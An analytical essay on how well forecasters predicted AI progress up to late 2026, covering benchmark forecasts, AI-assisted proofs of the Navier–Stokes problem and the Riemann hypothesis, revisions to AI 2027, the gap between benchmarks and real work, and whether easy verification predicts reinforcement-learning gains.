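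OpenAI had shown o3 in December 2024, so at least some of these forecasters could see what the new method did, which is a large advantage over the people who answered in 2021 and 2022. The later forecasters had also volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who gave such early dates predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

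Even this optimistic group guessed barely half the true revenue. The question used an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates many respondents had in mind would have led to at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure.

### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and he reports that it reached 94% by September 2026.

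Todd made this forecast about eight months after the newsletter readers made theirs, but the more recent information did not help him. The readers correctly expected 40% a full year before the date for which he predicted 32%. Todd says that in 2025 he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that the faster one then continued.

He also misjudged the scale. He now thinks that on a test where models still score low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Measured more exactly, by the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, from 10% to 20% a step of 0.81, and from 10% to 12% a step of only 0.20. FrontierMath scores rose by 3.5 units in 2025, from 2% to 40.7%. Another rise of that size would have given 96% at the end of 2026, close to what happened.

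But most of the rise in 2025 came from o3, which OpenAI had previewed before the year began. Measured from o3's 24%, the rise was only 0.78, and repeating it would have given 60%. So even on the better scale, the forecast depends on whether a forecaster treats a new method as part of the trend or as a one-time event.

The rest of the panel did worse than Todd on several questions. Most members expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, while Todd expected six. It reached three hours in April. Todd also forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year early. The outcomes for three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He and most others were right that AI would not yet have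 large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd published the review in October 2026, which somewhat favours his conclusion. A forecast for the end of that year can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. His revenue forecast of $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too optimistic, had not yet been resolved. The timing can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it does affect a count of how many forecasters expected progress to be slower or faster than it was.

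In a yearly collection by the LessWrong user jessicata, however, eight of the eleven graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI progress. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, but the best model got 37.2%. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human. Jessicata warns of a selection effect, since people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Members of a panel all answer the same question, including those with nothing striking to say, so their answers are better evidence of what informed people believed.

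Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. OpenAI met one such target by its own assessment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, the month it had named a year earlier. OpenAI set the goal, decided what would count as meeting it and judged the result. It also controls the staff and computers that produced the result, so meeting the target was closer to keeping to a plan than to making a forecast.

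### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off in pure mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of those seven problems. Todd himself gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

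On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Two weeks later, mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from.

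The proof with the best independent checking concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the statement and the proof as correct a day later.

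The Clay Institute has not accepted either result. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In December the institute had still not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof (both are quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a Navier–Stokes paper of their own on 20 November. That paper cannot count as an outcome yet because its proof needs a numerical certificate, which they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared.

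The survey's accuracy therefore depends on how the question is worded. If AI only has to play a central part in a correct proof, that happened in 2026, about 28 years before the median date. If AI has to do the work alone, only OpenAI's result qualifies, and outsiders have checked it less thoroughly. A bet on the prize itself could not pay out before late 2028.

Counting forecasts only as right or wrong can also hide who came closest. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marks this as false, but he missed by less than nine months. Even OpenAI, which made the first claim, had been too cautious when it publicly expected "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026.

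Todd attributes his error to expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and solving problems that require a new idea. Extending the FrontierMath trend correctly would not have fixed the error, because the mistake was in how he inferred one ability from the other.

### Who was right about the route?

The best-known forecast of which AI methods would produce which capabilities is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) sorts the scenario's main claims by how they turned out.

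| Claim made in 2021 | Kind of claim | Nardo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents and groups of agents | Route | Right |
| By 2023, revenue can pay for training runs of over $100 million | Level | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 operations | Level | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Level | Right |
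| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Behaviour | Right |
| A surge of AI propaganda | Society | Happened, but less than he feared |
| The internet splits into ideological camps | Society | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personal feeds sort people into bubbles | Society | Mostly wrong |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Society | Wrong, by Kokotajlo's own account |

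The order in the first row is impressive because Kokotajlo published it about half a year before Jason Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting and three years before o1. But the row describes what models would do more than how developers would train them. Nardo does not credit him with foreseeing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which made written reasoning so effective. A reader in 2021 would have learned much more about which products to expect than about which research to watch.

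Luck alone could produce a record like Kokotajlo's if enough people made predictions. If 200 people each made five independent predictions with even odds, about six would get all five right, and those six would be the ones people still quote. But few people wrote scenarios as detailed as Kokotajlo's in 2021, and most of his claims had worse than even odds at the time, so luck is a weaker explanation for his record than for those in the example.

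The pattern of his mistakes is also evidence that he was not just lucky. If the five correct claims had been distributed at random among the nine in the table, all five would have fallen outside the "society" group only one time in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because Nardo sorted the claims knowing the outcomes and was arguing that technical forecasts are easier. The five successes are also related. Nardo thinks forecasters like Kokotajlo did well by taking steadily rising graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, and that one correct judgement could account for most of the successes.

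A second forecast by someone whom people had already singled out is a better test, because nobody chose the author in hindsight. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. The scenario gave the leading company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. It also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026. The technical forecasts again held up better than the political ones. This record is moderate evidence of skill, though most of the scenario's events still lie ahead.

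Todd's forecast of which methods would drive progress deserves less credit. In March 2025 he claimed that pre-training, reinforcement learning, inference compute and scaffolding for agents would all keep working through 2028, and he says that so far they have. But all four were already producing gains when he wrote, so he was predicting that those gains would continue. He also set no threshold for "keep working", and the four methods cover most of what developers do, so the claim is hard to refute. He did take some risk in including pre-training, which had looked stalled after GPT-4.5 and then recovered. Todd named the right methods, but his numerical forecasts were too low.

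Jack Gallagher bet in October 2024 that within a year developers would mostly have stopped using Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in training. jessicata grades this as partly correct. A newer procedure called Muon became popular, and the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 used it. Gallagher's prediction could more easily have been proved wrong than Todd's, so its partial success is better evidence of good judgement than full success would be for Todd's.

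### AI 2027 and its revisions

Assessments of *AI 2027* have changed several times as new data came in. In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, while one curve in the scenario reached four hours by the end of that year. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong reader called this strong evidence against the curve, and another noted that scores on software repairs were ten points below the scenario's projection. But by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, only a few months later than the curve projected.

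The authors also changed their dates. In 2025, Eli Lifland's median settings put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032. The group defines this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, writing that all of them now expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's review of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

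The new dates came from several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. In the runs of the old model where the speed-up reached 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

Keeping only the runs that match the measurement is risky when the measurement is uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose a forecaster gives a large AI-driven speed-up a 4% chance, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The probability should rise to 11%, or to 29% if the evidence is ten times as likely. Keeping only the matching runs amounts to raising it to 100%. However, an unexpected result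 can also mean that the model was wrong to give 4% in the first place, and Lifland and colleagues spend part of their post looking for faults in their model. Their straight-line forecasts don't require selecting runs, but they still draw on much of the same evidence from one company.

The forecasters have changed their minds, but the outcome is not yet known. An estimate of current capabilities surprised them, and better measurement could still lower it.

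### Naam's objection

All the scores above could be right and still be weak evidence about useful work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the fall in solar power prices, argues this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He compares METR's time horizons with data from inside AI companies. METR has not measured the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from Epoch AI's index, on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

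Naam finds that AI systems succeed at real research tasks 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear assignments and faulty tools. His benchmark-based estimates are much longer, at about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). Naam adds that the gap is growing, because the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

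OpenAI's own summary, *Research acceleration* (2026), sounds more favourable. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose even faster on longer ones. Applying METR's curve to the published figures reconciles the two accounts. The bottom two rows of the table below are rough estimates that assume task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

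| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. OpenAI's agents learned to finish many more long tasks but did not become much more reliable on short ones. Naam is right about reliability, but his claim that real-world progress is far slower than the forecasts holds mainly for the 80% horizon. Both conclusions rest on a curve through two points, which is weak evidence, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of those points.

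Success also varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. The average therefore changes when researchers delegate a different mix of work. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

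METR had already conceded much of Naam's point. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. The 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and work inside OpenAI is smaller than the gap METR reported for vision tasks. This supports METR's measurements, but it doesn't justify reading them as a general statement about work.

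Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed. Naam accepts that they were generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A ten-hour benchmark task might then correspond to a one-hour task at OpenAI. If specialists were ten times as fast, the gap there would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. METR's tasks are also easier in other ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself had named: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty.

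If real-world horizons grow as fast as benchmark ones, the gap between them would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. The rough calculation suggests equally fast growth for 50% success but not for 80%.

Unreliable agents can also be very useful if their work is easy to check. Infobae describes an OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to an engineer of average experience using a 2024 model. Revenue has grown faster than nearly all forecasters expected, which suggests that the benchmarks have some connection with useful work. But neither fact means that a company could leave the agents unsupervised, an assumption that *AI 2027* depends on.

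In 2025 Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, predicted this disagreement between METR's results and real work. He expected that within 21 months models would beat METR's eight-hour tasks but could not reliably do a day's work as a software engineer. Claude Mythos Preview passed eight hours at 50% success within about a year, and OpenAI's agents still fail most of its four- to eight-hour tasks. He also expected slower growth in real work, which has been right so far at 80% success.

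### What the errors have in common

Forecasters made most of their large errors on benchmarks when they relied on results from before a new method had shown its effects. The MATH forecasting contest took place before chain-of-thought prompting, and the 2022 tournament took place before models were trained to reason. Todd had seen reasoning models but gave the older trend half the weight. The newsletter readers of early 2025 were close on most benchmarks, but they could already see o3's scores, so their success is weak evidence that they would foresee the effect of the next method.

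Forecasters who expected too much usually assumed that an ability would quickly lead to dependable work, public alarm or political influence. These outcomes also depend on checking, habits and institutions, which a new training method does not change by itself. Raising every forecast by the same factor would therefore not be a good correction, since it would have improved the forecasts for FrontierMath and revenue but worsened those for public concern and political persuasion.

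Forecast errors also tend to occur together. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges for ten benchmarks each year should miss about one a year on average. But if a new method affects all ten benchmarks, the forecaster may miss none for several years and then eight or nine in the same year. A good record from years without a new method shows how well someone extends a trend, but it is almost no evidence that their ranges are wide enough for a year when the method changes.

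## Does the way a method works show what it will be good at?

A forecaster can often tell from how a method learns which kinds of task it will improve first, but rarely when or by how much. The best-supported example is reinforcement learning, which has improved models most on tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. Researchers mostly described this pattern after it had begun, and it has exceptions. People now apply similar reasoning to methods still in development, but few of their predictions are precise enough to score.

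### What a task demands

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts two ways of forecasting. One is to extrapolate from past progress, and the other is to reason from what a task demands, based on how much training data exists, how many resources it takes to tell good attempts from bad ones, and how much computation the human brain needs for the task. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do a little, and that reasoning from demands is much better for tasks that AI cannot do at all.

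Several AI forecasts that aged badly assumed that future systems would be better versions of the ones that existed at the time. In a 2013 paper on how far computers could take over different jobs, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could write rules for. Later in that decade, when most AI systems learned from labelled examples, some economists described AI as a machine for making predictions. A table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do has no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation.

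The same assumption can determine an economic forecast. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from three figures: language models could help with 20% of tasks, automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, and each automated task would become 17.6% more productive. Multiplying them gives 0.8%. If new methods raised the first figure to 60% and nothing else changed, the result would be 2.4%, so the forecast depends on which tasks future methods can help with.

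For tasks with no trend to extend, Erdil starts from the human brain, which he estimates performs about 10^15 operations per second. A person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, so learning everything an adult knows takes about 10^24 operations. Developers already have that much compute and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to produce one. AI developers have used at most 10^30 so far, and he assumes they are equally likely to find such an algorithm during each tenfold increase between those two numbers. If the computation they have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will have covered 3 of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but he thinks the resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030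 is too low.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^39 operations were certain to be enough, three steps out of nine would give 33% before halving. The result is also a single probability for everything people can do, so it can't be used to predict which abilities will come first.

To predict the order in which AI will reach human level at different tasks, Erdil asks where AI has more data than people and where evolution has given people less of an advantage. Evolution has refined sight and movement for far longer than scientific reasoning, so he expected AI to reach human level in science before sight and movement. An influential 2023 study had treated jobs that need scientific skills as better protected from automation by language models. The mathematical results of 2026 fit Erdil's order. But he wrote six months after OpenAI announced o1, when models were already improving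 quickly at mathematics, so this was only partly a prediction.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

In 2025 two other researchers turned one of Erdil's questions, how hard it is to tell good attempts from bad ones, into a general rule. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

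Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, similarly links progress on a task to whether a model can practise it. The model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for the good ones. He named mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers as tasks that advance quickly, and said that creative work, strategy, and tasks that need common sense and knowledge of a particular situation lag behind.

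The time needed to check each attempt matters so much because training can involve millions of attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million during its training. A thousand computers could check them all in about an hour and a half if each check took one second, but an expert who spent ten minutes reading each attempt would need about 440 years of full-time work.

Developers can also make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for competition problems and writing thorough tests for a program. In a post on verifiability, Kim separates problems a computer can check directly from those it can check only with a known answer. This matters for discoveries because nobody has an answer key for an open conjecture. A model can still practise on one in Lean, which checks a proof without comparing it to a known one.

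### Testing the rule on reinforcement learning

If Wei and Karpathy are right, reinforcement learning should have improved mathematics and programming more than prose, judgement or physical work. Figures that Jared Kaplan published in December 2026 come close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. Better pre-training can hardly explain the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3, so the likely causes are later training and longer reasoning. However, the index consists largely of programming and mathematics, so these scores are not evidence that other abilities improved less.

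Mathematics provides the strongest support. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude, in an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, failed to prove it but raised the share of the relevant zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The later proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude extended a 1969 argument about a simpler related problem.

The same proof also shows that progress is uneven. Alpöge published only the Lean code because the machine-written prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Claude succeeded within weeks at producing the proof and shortening it, and a computer can check both the proof's correctness and its length.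 Mathematicians were still waiting in December for a clear explanation, and a computer can't easily check whether they will find one clear.

Even in mathematics, people have to do part of the checking. Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but it does not confirm that this statement is the famous conjecture. Lean's library already contained an agreed version of the Riemann hypothesis, and International Business Times reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's version matched it.

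Prose has improved less, although people disagree about how much. Mowshowitz calls AI systems remarkably bad at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the beginning of a scene from an obscure detective novel and found that they continued it better when she asked them to predict the next passage than when she asked them to write it. This suggests that pre-training had taught the models more about good prose than they usually show, and that later training had not helped. In the same post, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls one of the newest models, Google's Gemini Neon, great at writing. Writing lacks Wei's first property, because two informed readers do not agree on what a good solution is.

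Evidence about models' judgement is mostly anecdotal. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from around August 2026, describes models that can solve open problems but have "sub-intern level judgement" in many areas, even within software engineering. It adds that developers had worked hard to make reinforcement learning carry over to tasks that lack good checks, with modest results by then.

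In physical work, checking an attempt is often easy, but making one takes time and money. A car's sensors register a crash immediately, but a developer cannot let a car crash a million times to teach it to drive. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation, according to Transformer. The journalist who reported this passed her driving test after 50 supervised hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on roads, though they learned to drive long before reaching that total. Karpathy's account covers this case better than a rule about checking alone, because it also requires many attempts.

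### Cases that do not fit

GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs in 2020 but got one in five three-digit additions wrong. Addition is far easier to check than prose, so the rule that easily checked abilities come first would have put the two in the wrong order. The rule failed because GPT-3 learned from pre-training, which rewards predicting human text, and the internet contains a great deal of good prose but few worked additions of any particular pair of numbers. Ease of checking therefore helps to forecast only what reinforcement learning will do, and a forecaster still has to know which method will dominate.

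Some tasks are easy to check but still out of reach. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. The task has the first four of Wei's properties but lacks the fifth, because a guess that is nearly right gets no reward. Every attempt fails, so reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from.

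Other failures seem to come from a lack of practice. MindStudio's *Andrej Karpathy's Verifiability Thesis* describes a model that could reorganise a large program but advised someone to walk to a car wash, leaving the car behind. Anyone can spot that mistake in a second, so it cannot have happened because the answer was hard to check. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy has since conceded that ability also depends on what companies choose to train on, as with chess. This makes the rule harder to use, because outsiders don't know what companies will choose.

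Wei also contrasts competition mathematics with translation from Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and Canada that few people speak. Data explains the difference better than the difficulty of checking, which Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* treats as the explanation. There is very little Tlingit text to learn from, but a program can compare a translation with a human one about as easily for Tlingit as for French.

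Three conditions together fit these cases better than cheap checking alone.

| Task | Automatic check | Many cheap attempts | Early successes to build on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes, on easier theorems | AI has helped to solve famous open problems |
| Programs with tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very strong |
| Fiction | No | Yes | Yes, from pre-training | Disputed, behind mathematics |
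| Driving | Mostly | Only in simulation | Yes | In use, after enormous practice |
| Factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes | Yes | Yes | No | Out of reach |

The conditions describe broad kinds of task, but they do not help much in predicting which problems of one kind will be solved. All 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark use the same checker, and people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October. A forecaster who knew only that the problems were easy to check could not have predicted which ones would be solved.

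### Was the rule a prediction?

People mostly used the way reinforcement learning works to explain the first gains in mathematics and programming after they had happened. Wei and Karpathy wrote after o1 and DeepSeek-R1 came out, so they already knew what reinforcement learning had improved. Cook's post is a little earlier, from November 2024, but it is about using AI rather than training it. He argued that unreliable answers are still useful if people can check them.

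The best early version of this prediction came from Villalobos and Atkinson, who wrote in a July 2023 report that extra inference compute would help most on tasks where answers are easy to check. Frey and Osborne had come close in 2013, when they wrote that computers would do well where people can measure success and readily evaluate it. They were wrong about the reason, because they thought a programmer would have to write the procedure, but forecasts based on their criterion alone would have been quite accurate.

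Wei's supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But, as he says himself, researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check. Suppose 95 of 100 benchmarks are easy to check, and AI solves 80% of each kind. Then 76 of the 80 solved benchmarks will be easy to check, even though ease of checking made no difference to whether AI solved them.

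Events since Karpathy's post of November 2025 are a fairer test of the rule. AI has gone much further in mathematics than most researchers expected, while people have continued to complain about its prose and judgement. That pattern counts in favour of the rule, as does the speed with which Claude shortened the Riemann proof. Wei's own prediction, that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years", is still unresolved. The word "solvable" makes it hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a problem AI has failed to solve has no feasible solution.

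### Continual learning

The three questions about data, reward and compute also apply to methods that do not yet work well. Of these, people have bet most openly on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Developers of current language models freeze the weights before release, so if a user corrects a mistake on Monday, the model can repeat it on Tuesday unless software saves the correction as text and adds it to the prompt.

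The main technical difficulty in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task moves the weights wherever the new loss is lower, and nothing in that loss preserves what the old task needed. For example, a model with a single weight w might have a loss of (w − 1)² on an old task and (w + 1)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1, where the old loss is 0. Training on the new task then moves w to −1, and the old loss rises to 4. If developers instead minimise (w + 1)² + (w − 1)², which adds a penalty for moving away from 1, w settles at 0 and both losses are 1, so the model forgets less of the old task but also learns less of the new one.

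Real networks have billions of weights, so some settings of those weights may suit both tasks, but it is hard to know when training will find them. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) says that researchers had many ways to reduce forgetting but little theory of when and why learning fails, and proposes such a theory for deep, wide networks.

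Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes several substitutes that developers use. They can mix old training data with the new, or freeze the main model and train a small set of additional weights (low-rank adaptation). They can also give the model a very long prompt or a searchable database. Agentic Up's *Continual learning in mid-2026* (2026) describes systems that sort and condense their stored notes between sessions and retrain the main model only occasionally. Google's Titans design goes further by including a small memory network that changes its own weights when something unexpected happens, while the core model stays frozen.

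The best results so far from continual learning are much narrower than the promised AI worker that improves on the job as a new employee does. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of machine data from the German manufacturer Bosch, during which 25 product configurations came into use. Models had to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on the older ones. Continual learning reduced measures related to maintenance costs by more than 40% compared with other approaches, including ordinary fine-tuning.

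Researchers have had some success adding facts to language models. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including a World Cup that Brazil wins, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. Its method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles and practice questions about the events, then trains another model on them. After this training, one of Google's Gemma models answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% after another method, according to Inc. Russia. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures such as wind speeds, where a database search worked better. The group has not yet tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

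In November 2026, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported that researchers at six US universities got a model with 27 billion weights to edit some of them directly, without training. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would need to for continual learning. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and no other group is known to have repeated the experiment.

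The three questions help explain why Bosch's factory was a good place to start. Its machines constantly produce data, and the company eventually finds out whether a machine failed. A conversation with an office assistant rarely ends with a reliable score, and a hostile user could teach the model something false. If the conditions that worked for reinforcement learning apply here too, continual learning should become useful first in software with automatic tests and much later in management or teaching. Compute looks like a smaller obstacle, since the extra weights for one user can take no more memory than a short phone video.

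In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) argues that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and he doubts that preventing forgetting was the right goal. If he is right, a method that prevents forgetting might still not produce an agent that can learn a job.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often as a result of an action. A video generator can do this by predicting every pixel. Yann LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first compresses its input into a short numerical description and then predicts the next description. Predicting pixels requires drawing every leaf on a moving tree, while a JEPA can leave the leaves out of its description and keep the approaching car. Training has to prevent the network from giving every scene the same description, which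 would make its predictions trivially correct.

To act, a program can propose several sequences of movements, use the model to predict where each would lead, and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command, though it had not seen them before. LeCun has since left Meta and started AMI Labs to build such models. Supporters hope the models will eventually plan abstract work too, such as a business's entry into a new market.

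World models have plenty of video to train on, and each new moment of it shows whether the model's prediction was right. That makes progress in perception and simple movement plausible. But video of people and objects rarely records which actions caused what, so data about actions is much scarcer. Business decisions are even harder to learn from, because a company enters a market once and cannot replay the attempt. Planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2's result therefore supports the forecast for robots but gives little support to the one for office work.

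### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who helped to develop reinforcement learning, wants agents to learn almost everything from their own actions. A central method is temporal difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The agent estimates the value of its situation, acts, and then corrects the estimate using the situation it reaches:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

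V(s) is the estimated value of the old situation and V(s′) that of the new one. The reward received on the way is r, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, V(s′) is 0.8, r is 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. V(s) then rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53. The agent can therefore learn at every step, without waiting for the task to end.

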